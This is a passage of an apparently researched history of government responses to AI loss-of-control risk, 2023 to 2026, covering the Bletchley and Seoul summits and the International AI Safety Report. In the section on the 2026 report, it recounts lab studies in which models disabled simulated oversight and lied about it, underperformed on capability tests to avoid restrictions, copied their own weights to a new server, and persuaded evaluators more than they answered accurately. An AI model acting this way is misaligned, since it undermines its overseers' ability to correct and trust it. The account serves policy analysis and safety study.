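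Sunak now had people on his own staff who could judge what an executive told him. Bengio and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, joined the taskforce's advisory board alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Two early partners were ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, and the Center for AI Safety, which had written the extinction statement. This expertise came largely from people who already took the risk seriously. The taskforce also depended on the companies for access to their models, which they had promised but were not legally required to provide.

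### New York and Strasbourg

Britain used its July presidency of the UN Security Council to convene the Council's first formal meeting on AI. The record of the *9381st meeting* (2023) opens with António Guterres, the secretary-general, who told members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He did not explain how such a catastrophe might happen, and most of his speech dealt with terrorism, disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. He favoured a new UN body and named the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model, although he noted that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross borders while leaving very little trace.

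The Council heard two outside experts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned about misuse and unpredictable systems but did not talk about extinction. He compared AI developers to people building engines without understanding combustion. He asked governments to learn to test AI systems themselves, because there were no agreed standards for testing and companies knew far more than their regulators. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thought that present systems had no real understanding, but that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He said nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades.

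Few governments took this up in their own statements. China's ambassador wanted people to be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments, which is close to the concern about control. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister proposed negotiating a treaty if credible evidence of existential risk emerged. He also told the Council that AI models had become "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement. Researchers thought this might happen in the future, but nobody had shown it in the systems of 2023.

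The British and American statements did not mention existential risk. Britain's omission is more surprising because it came eight weeks after the Downing Street meeting. The dangers Britain listed were weapons of mass destruction, disinformation and battlefield decisions, all of which the Council already dealt with. Brazil cautioned against treating AI mainly as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. The Council held its next formal meeting on AI in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

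Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, went further than any of them by reading the extinction statement word for word to the European Parliament on 13 September (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and added that AI was moving faster than its developers had anticipated.

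The sentence included no remedy, so she proposed her own: passing the EU's AI Act quickly, setting minimum global standards, and creating an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups. A panel is a reasonable answer to a risk that experts disagree about. But the AI Act had been proposed in 2021, and she had promised AI legislation before she took office, so the warning mostly added urgency to plans she already had.

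### The executive order

Biden, meanwhile, was hearing from critics of the industry. On 20 June he met Tristan Harris, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and others in San Francisco. "I have a lot to learn", he told reporters beforehand, according to The Spokesman-Review. Civil rights and labour groups pressed the White House to concentrate on harm AI was already doing, such as mistaken arrests after faulty facial recognition. His scientific advisers devoted two meetings to AI, and he heard a Nobel laureate explain how it might help to study the origins of the universe. Barack Obama advised Biden's staff. At one cabinet meeting the members tried ChatGPT themselves, and somebody asked it for a bioweapon, which it could not provide.

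The clearest picture of loss of control in these accounts came from a film, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Biden watched it one evening at Camp David with Reed, who told Boak and O'Brien that if Biden had not already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The film probably influenced him less than the months of meetings did. Still, it shows the AI as sentient, which the technical argument for loss of control does not require.

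Biden signed the order on 30 October. It runs to about 20,000 words, and its opening lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, stifled competition and threats to national security as risks. The Commerce Department was to write guidance on watermarking to address the worry about voice clones and fake pictures. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require leading developers to give the government their safety test results.

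The research on control appears in the order's definition of "dual-use foundation models", the models covered by its reporting duty. The definition gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and permitting the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Until officials settled on a better criterion, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, probably several times as many as GPT-4 had needed. Companies had to report their plans to train such models, so the government could learn about one before its release.

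This offered a mechanism, which the extinction statement had lacked, and a modest remedy, but hardly anyone quoted it. Reed told Politico that the White House worried about home-made bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do", and scammers were the threat most people could picture.

### Whose interest did the warnings serve?

Throughout the year critics suspected the companies of stressing distant dangers for their own benefit. In their view, a company that warned its product could end the world was also advertising the product's power, and talking about extinction let it avoid talking about bias or copyright. They also argued that licensing advanced models would favor established companies, which could afford the lawyers that new ones couldn't. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, made this last charge in October, accusing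 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture their regulators. LeCun's employer had an interest in the matter too, since Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from licensing.

The companies did not invent the concern. Bostrom and others were writing about it before OpenAI existed, Bengio and Russell had no AI model to sell, and Hinton had left Google, which did. At the Security Council, the warning about extinction came from the scientist at a Chinese state academy, not from Anthropic's co-founder. Executives may still have found a sincere concern useful.

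Their resistance to some rules is harder to interpret. On 24 May, the day he met Sunak, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back two days later. In June, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the Act's high-risk category. OpenAI may have wanted to choose its regulation, welcoming licences for future models while opposing duties on the products it was already selling. It would hardly have lobbied this way if it wanted heavy regulation to crush its rivals.

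The two open letters make a better test, because one asked AI companies to stop training and the other asked nothing of them. Bengio and Russell signed both. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the second. They may have thought a pause unworkable, or feared that less careful rivals would overtake them, and many people without shares in an AI company held the same views. Still, their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up to reduce the risk.

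The companies helped shape the first American rules. At the May meeting, officials gave them a month to propose ways of governing their own industry. Reed's office then worked with them on a list of voluntary commitments, including outside testing before release, which the White House announced in July. Critics called the commitments toothless, and administration officials replied that this was what could be done in a month.

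The charge that frontier risks distracted governments from existing harms is weaker, at least in Washington. Most of Biden's order concerns harm that was already happening. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had spent the summer trying to keep the White House focused on algorithmic bias, was "thrilled" with it. Reed said his job was "to lose sleep over both". The charge is stronger in London, where a taskforce created partly to improve public services had turned towards frontier risks by September. But the taskforce was also the body most likely to reduce the companies' influence, because its researchers could test a model and tell Sunak if an executive was wrong. At the end of October they were preparing to present their first work at the summit he was about to host.

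## The Bletchley summit and its declaration, November 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023, about 150 ministers, executives, researchers and campaigners met at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Sunak had agreed with Biden in June that Britain would host the meeting, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Its scope depended heavily on choices British officials had made before the summit.

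### Setting the agenda

Officials first had to decide which systems to discuss, and chose "frontier AI", which was partly an industry term. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum and defined frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that this definition was a moving target that let every existing model escape regulation, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

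*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defined frontier models slightly differently, as those that "match or exceed" the best models of the day. This definition included GPT-4 and its rivals, which addressed half of Strait's complaint. The scope still excluded less capable general-purpose models. It also excluded narrow systems, which do a single task, unless they had dangerous abilities, as a model for bioengineering might.

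Officials chose to focus the summit on two risks, misuse and loss of control. They wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation were best left to work already under way nationally and in bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. Limiting the agenda made sense for a two-day meeting, but people who worked on those other harms could easily take it to mean that the harms mattered less.

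The guest list caused similar trouble. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, planned for about 100 people because he wanted a focused discussion and the venue was small, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 companies and trade bodies on the published list, half of them headquartered in the United States. The UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes 46 academic and civil society organisations. Some, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, were critics of the industry, but none was a trade union. Michael Frank of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that most of the civil society groups in town for the summit were not on the list and met at the British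 Library instead.

Sunak's most contentious invitation was to China. He defended it before the summit, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, agreed with him in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Martin assumed Sunak had needed American consent, and pointed out that excluding China would not have slowed its AI development.

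Inviting China restricted the conversation. Frank noticed that participants talked about cyberattacks by criminals and other non-state groups, whereas officials in Washington worried a great deal about attacks by the Chinese state. Britain had worked to get China to attend, so it was unlikely to put Chinese hacking on the agenda.

### The discussion paper

On 25 October, a week before the summit, the UK government published its analysis of the risks. One part drew on intelligence assessments, and the Government Office for Science wrote another after consulting more than 50 experts. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper, was the part most relevant to the worry about control. Its eight expert reviewers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both advised the government's taskforce, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI. Officials stressed that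 the paper represented neither government policy nor the reviewers' views.

The paper describes two ways in which people could lose control. In the first, they gradually hand over decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking the decisions back becomes too hard. This could happen without any system resisting. The paper compares it to climate change, which many people can recognise but not stop.

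In the second, an AI system itself acts to reduce human control. It would need a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person who gives the system a harmful objective, such as self-preservation, or from goals its developers never intended.

Officials reported only early signs of the relevant abilities. Models could keep up a lie in simple deception games. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model set up to favour one opinion, and were considerably more likely to share that opinion afterwards. No model could copy itself and survive independently online, although some could do parts of the task. The officials concluded that such abilities did not yet pose significant risks, and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

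They were less careful with the word "misaligned". They wrote that organisations were already deploying misaligned systems, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical software that misdiagnoses patients. The first example fits, because an algorithm that learns to hold people's attention may end up promoting extremist videos. But software can misdiagnose a patient simply because it is bad at diagnosis, which is an ordinary malfunction. Elsewhere they described discrimination by a biased model as "a kind of alignment problem". Using the word this broadly could appeal to governments that cared mostly about bias, but it obscured what was distinctive about a system pursuing the wrong goal.

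The introduction also describes the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. Later in the paper, officials discuss a loss of control that could itself be permanent and catastrophic. It is hard to see how distrust could be the greater danger, and the claim was probably meant to reassure readers that the government still wanted AI to succeed.

### From a research claim to a diplomatic phrase

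The declaration mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This phrase rests on two research claims with very different support, and the discussion paper's footnotes cite sources for both.

The better-supported claim is that a system can learn a goal nobody meant to teach it. The footnotes cite laboratory studies of this, including the one with the coin-seeking agent. The other claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist human control. For this, officials cited a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and later papers that develop the argument. The coin-seeking study was not evidence for this second claim, because the agent did not resist human control.

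In the discussion paper, officials wrote without qualification that preventing unintended goals is "an unsolved technical research problem" and that researchers had seen many examples in the lab. But they used "may" and "might" when discussing whether future systems would act to reduce human control. They reported that some researchers consider this the default outcome, while others doubt that anyone can assess such scenarios. They gave no probability.

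Sunak condensed all this into a few sentences when he spoke at the Royal Society the next day. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) covers weapons, terrorism and crime, then says that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes call superintelligence. Sunak read out the extinction statement from May. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

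Sunak was right that experts disagreed, but he did not mention unintended goals or how developers train AI, so anyone hearing about the danger for the first time would have had to guess why a superintelligent machine might turn on people. He also left out the gradual handover of decisions to AI, which is easier to picture and doesn't require superintelligence. He called a loss of control "most unlikely", though the paper had reported that experts were split over how likely it was.

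Sunak's overall position was still reasonable, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect, but it was hard to convey. Martin enjoyed a newspaper headline in which Sunak told people not to be alarmist while admitting that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war, which went further than the extinction statement had.

Governments agreed the declaration on the summit's opening day, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) first mentions frontier AI in its fourth paragraph, after three paragraphs on AI's benefits, development goals, human rights, fairness, privacy and bias. British officials had left several of these subjects to other forums, but governments called such issues "critically important" in the declaration.

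In the fourth paragraph of the declaration, governments accepted that "substantial risks may arise" from deliberate misuse or from a failure of alignment. Sunak had left out the second cause, so on this point the diplomats stayed closer to the research. But their wording was softer than that of the British officials, who had written in the introduction to the summit about "loss of control" and about systems "aligned with our values and intentions". The diplomats replaced "loss" with "issues" and "our values and intentions" with "human intent", probably avoiding "our values" because the text was for China, Saudi Arabia and the United States. However, "human intent" doesn't specify which humans, so an AI system that faithfully helps a terrorist would also count as aligned.

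The declaration's next sentence attributes the risks partly to capabilities that people do not fully understand and so find hard to predict. This is true of some risks, but it misses the problem of alignment. A developer could measure everything a model can do and still not know what goals it had learned. The White House had made a similar mistake in 2016, when it summed up safety research as the search for common sense.

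Later in the declaration, the governments said that the most significant capabilities of these models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They avoided the words "extinction" and "existential", but they also left out the disagreement among experts, which British officials had mentioned repeatedly in their discussion paper. The 28 governments and the EU therefore sounded more certain that an unintended catastrophe is possible than the British analysis available to them.

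The signatories were much more cautious about what to do. They resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They said the companies building the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but created no way to enforce it.

Participants went further in the closed discussions, where they did not have to agree on a joint text. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the summaries of eight roundtables, including one on loss of control chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. Her group thought that current models posed no existential risk and were fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, and thought that tighter restrictions, or even a pause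 in some aspects of frontier development, might be suitable in the near term. Frank quoted its reassurance about current models in his debrief but left out the sentence about future ones.

### What Harris meant by "existential"

On the afternoon of 1 November, Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) began with what people often call the existential threats of AI. Her two examples, cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions, were both forms of misuse. She didn't mention loss of control, although the executive order Biden had signed two days earlier covered models capable of evading human oversight.

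She then described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked. She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Her last example was disinformation, which she suggested was existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to those facing individuals.

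This is a fair description of what these people suffer, and few of them would be comforted to hear that humanity will survive. But a court can release a wrongly imprisoned man, even if it can't give him back the lost years. After an existential catastrophe in the researchers' sense, nobody would be left to compensate the victims or correct the mistake. If "existential" covers both, governments can't use it to decide which risks need action before the first failure. Present harms are serious enough that Harris could have argued for tackling them without using the word.

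Participants at Bletchley also used "existential" in her sense, whether they took it from her or reached it independently. Another roundtable concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The same document included Teo's summary, in which a group using the word differently found that current models posed no existential risk.

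Sunak's and Harris's speeches differed more than their policies did. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute that would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, and Harris announced an American institute that would write standards for testing models. Martin thought Harris had handled the tension "a little more deftly" than Sunak, because she made clear that the US government cared most about practical problems.

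### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics made Harris's complaint more bluntly than she did. In June, the editors of Nature had urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, also quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. After Sunak's speech, experts told Computer Weekly that he still put too much emphasis on speculative catastrophes (*Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*). Frank reports that some campaigners suspected powerful companies had co-opted the idea of AI safety.

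The objection combines two claims. The first is that the extreme risks are too speculative to deserve much attention. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, made a version of this claim in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), where he compared long-term forecasts to mathematical extrapolation, which often does no better than chance. The second is that attention to extreme risks draws attention away from present harms. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. For example, if leaders have time for both kinds of risk, even an exaggerated fear of extinction need not leave victims of bias any worse off.

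Martin offers the most persuasive case for the second claim, because he saw something similar happen. A decade or two earlier, he writes, governments had sincerely but wrongly emphasised a coming "Cyber 9/11". They diverted effort to a threat that turned out to be close to non-existent, and paid less attention to the flaws in ordinary software that let criminals and foreign states steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that hype about extinction would divert effort in the same way. One precedent can't settle the matter, and governments have also made the opposite mistake. Before 2020 many prepared too little for a pandemic, another rare catastrophe that experts had warned about.

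The best direct test is an experiment on the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second had 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. All participants then rated the risks.

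Participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential risks, whichever headlines they had read. In the third study, they rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms and AI as less capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two as about equal. The similar impact ratings are odd if participants took extinction literally, which suggests that some of them didn't.

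Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point in both studies that used a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, that concern rose by 0.18 points on the same scale.

One result did point towards distraction, as people in the second study who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons. The third study found no such effect, but it included no British participants, so the experiment did not show whether Britons would have reacted differently. The article's title is therefore a bit too confident. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in the text,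 where they report no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

The experiment also can't reproduce months of news coverage, in which a story about extinction may take the place of one about wrongful arrests. Participants read a few headlines once and then answered questions about each kind of risk, so they could worry about one without worrying less about another.

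Ministers have a limited number of officials, meetings and places in the legislative timetable, so they may neglect a problem that still worries them. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to compare how governments divided their staff, money and time before and after they took up extreme risks. Surveys of public or ministerial opinion can't show this.

Ministers may also respond to different messages than the public does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Risks to jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even around the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. The researchers want to mobilise the public, as do the organisations most of them work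 for, but they had no obvious reason to want this result. Yet Sunak and von der Leyen chose to quote warnings about existential risk. If talk of extinction has crowded out other concerns, it is more likely to have done so in government than among voters.

Events at Bletchley give the critics some support. British officials kept bias and job losses out of the summit's main focus. But participants raised them, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records their demand that governments tackle present harms with the same energy as frontier risks. Meanwhile, the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, which Britain welcomed. Sunak had also said he would not rush to regulate AI, so frontier risks were not taking up parliamentary time that might have gone to a law on discrimination.

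### What the summit produced

On the second day, a smaller group reached the summit's most concrete result, an agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union, and AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China had endorsed the declaration the day before but was not part of this group.

The governments promised to develop their own ways of evaluating models, each "depending on their circumstances". The companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models. This was progress, because until then, as Sunak had pointed out, only the developers were testing the safety of AI. But the companies could still argue about what was appropriate, and the summit did not require a model to pass the tests before its release.

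Testing also worked better for some risks than for others. An examiner can ask a model for help making a weapon and see what it provides. It is much harder to find out whether a model has learned the wrong goal, especially if it can detect that it is being tested. Teo's group had called for rigorous tests and for more research into how loss of control could happen.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, published their safety policies just before the summit. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a roundtable on such policies. The roundtable called for improvements within "months, not years" and said company policies could not replace government standards and regulation.

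Sunak had also wanted a global expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with members nominated by the countries and organisations attending. He got a "State of the Science" report instead. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead the writing, with advisers from the participating countries, and the report became the *International AI Safety Report*. A single report was quicker to set up than a permanent panel, and could give governments a common account of the evidence before they met again.

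The participants left most of the difficult questions to the next summits, which South Korea and France agreed to host. Several participants thought the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Some suggested that governments test models during training, and others that any AI used in critical infrastructure have an infallible off-switch. The most demanding proposal was to treat a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. This would have given the new institutes' tests real consequences, but the participants postponed it to a later meeting.

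## Scientific assessments written for governments, 2024 to 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is probably the fullest account of loss of control that governments have commissioned. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Over the same period, governments set up their own institutes to test models, and companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. In 2026, scholars questioned both the reasoning and the evidence behind concern about loss of control.

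### Who writes it and who can change it

Bengio chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it under him, and staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior academics, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

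Governments choose the panel, but Bengio and colleagues limit it to technical feedback, which the writers incorporate "where appropriate". By contrast, member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had inspired Sunak's proposal, approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Under Bengio's arrangement, no delegation can weaken a sentence, whereas any delegation could at Bletchley. But no government has agreed to the contents, so a minister can praise the report without acting on it.

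For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated panel members, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. China was one of the countries, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, was not. The senior advisers hold very different views. They include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan and Nick Jennings. Jennings told MPs in 2016 that general AI was an extremely long way away.

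The 2026 International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, but readers tend to find some anyway. One heading in its executive summary states that "layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management". *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the sustainable development institute IISD, says the report "recommends" this. Antonio Krüger, a panel member who runs the German research centre DFKI, went further in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, calling for a German AI safety institute to put into practice what the report "is already indicating". That is his own conclusion, though he may be right that Germany needs one.

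### What changed between editions

The interim version came out at the Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley, as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes it as a draft. The first full edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's environmental impact as well as the dangers of the most advanced models.

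Bengio and colleagues dropped those four subjects in 2026 to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a new UN scientific panel would look at the wider effects. British officials had divided the subject in much the same way before Bletchley, and the same objection applies. Someone who reads only the 2026 report will learn a lot about loss of control and very little about biased software, although the evidence for bias is much firmer.

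The account of loss of control also became narrower. In the 2025 definition, which Barrett and colleagues quote, AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 chapter is stricter, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop overseeing it. The 2026 chapter covers only the active kind.

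A section on human autonomy covers a milder form of passive loss of control. It cites a study which found that after several months of working with AI, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. This is much less serious than a society being unable to take back the decisions it has handed to AI. The British discussion paper of 2023 had given passive loss of control as much prominence as the active kind.

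The newest edition also has more about the future, including four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

### The 2026 chapter, step by step

Bengio and colleagues distinguish loss of control from the ordinary misbehaviour of current systems and give three conditions for it. A system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity.

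They list seven relevant abilities:

- acting autonomously and carrying out plans
- deceiving people
- inferring what people believe and want
- using information about itself and its situation
- evading oversight
- persuading people
- copying itself and adapting to new surroundings

The definitions refer only to what a system observably does. They don't assume that it is conscious.

Most of the evidence on whether AI models deceive people or evade oversight comes from laboratories. One game-playing AI falsely told another player that it had been silent because it was on the phone with its girlfriend. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

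The case against imminent danger rested largely on agents' limited autonomy. Agents still failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and adapted badly to surprises, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When the chapter was written, they could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person half an hour. This part of the chapter quickly became dated because it draws on evidence published before December 2025. By late 2026 the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

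There was less evidence that a system could survive an attempt to shut it down. In one laboratory study, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Outside such set-ups, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Loss of control would also require a system to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world, which no system had done.

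Bengio and colleagues then consider why an AI system might try to escape control. A person could direct it to do so out of malice, or because they think AI should be free. Some users grow so attached to a chatbot that they might want to remove its restrictions. The researchers consider misalignment the more common concern. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made a model better at convincing them that its answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody had intended this, but Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether such outbursts are early signs of anything worse.

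The third condition is the setting in which people deploy the system, including how critical that setting is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself, while a customer service chatbot would not have that opportunity. Governments can act on this condition most directly, because they can decide that an AI agent should not have unrestricted access to a power grid before anyone has solved alignment. But the writers expect competition to push companies towards granting more access and spending less on safeguards.

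The assessment's account of expert disagreement is fair but not very informative. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about AI's future abilities, behaviour and deployment. It does not report how many experts hold each view or give a probability, so the "some" who find human extinction plausible could be a small minority or most of the field.

### Eight pages in three sentences

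The chapter is eight pages long and opens with a box of key points, which still mentions that experts disagree and explains misalignment in two sentences. Many policymakers will read only the executive summary, which gives loss of control one three-sentence paragraph. The first sentence defines it, and the second says that current systems lack the abilities it would require but are improving. The third warns that models increasingly recognise tests and find loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

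All of this is accurate, but the paragraph leaves out propensity and deployment, so it doesn't explain why a system would escape control or what a government could do about it. Sunak's Royal Society speech also didn't explain why a system would escape control. The paragraph also omits the disagreement among experts, which is among the first things a minister would need to know before spending money on the problem.

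Two ministers, Kanishka Narayan of Britain and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India, wrote forewords to the edition. Narayan wrote about security, opportunity and growth, and Vaishnaw about inclusion and immature risk management, but neither mentioned loss of control.

### What the safety institutes add

Unlike Bengio's report, which can only summarise what others have found, AI safety institutes can run their own tests, sometimes on models that are not yet public. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. In Seoul, leaders agreed to launch an international network of them, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Several institutes have since changed their names, including the British one, which became the AI Security Institute.

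The British institute's work on self-copying shows what such testing contributes. Asking whether an AI could copy itself and survive on the internet invites speculation, so the institute's researchers broke the question into smaller tasks that a model either completes or doesn't. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on the tasks related to obtaining computing power and were less consistent on the others. A minister can learn from these results which obstacles remain and ask a year later whether they still do.

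A test like this measures whether a model can copy itself, but gives little evidence of whether it would try to without being asked. Bengio and colleagues also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests run before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. An institute can therefore provide stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

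### The promise to define intolerable risk

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the main American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. The Chinese government did not sign the summit's declaration. More companies joined the commitments later, bringing the total to 20.

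These promises were much more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, gives the full text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and give examples. Companies were supposed to make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, though the text did not require that outsiders be able to do so. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

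The companies were to choose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate". The text mentions only "severe risks", not loss of control or misalignment, so each company could also decide which risks counted. Some included risks related to control. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the testing group METR, found thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and for models that replicate autonomously or automate AI research.

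Governments made a similar promise the next day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 nations would develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. The ministers' statement also covered AI's ability to evade human oversight, which it described more plainly than the Bletchley Declaration, which had referred to "issues of control".

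Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models, but said it would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside it. The results support his view. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers accept that a young industry might score poorly against such a demanding standard. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the standard alone doesn't explain the low scores.

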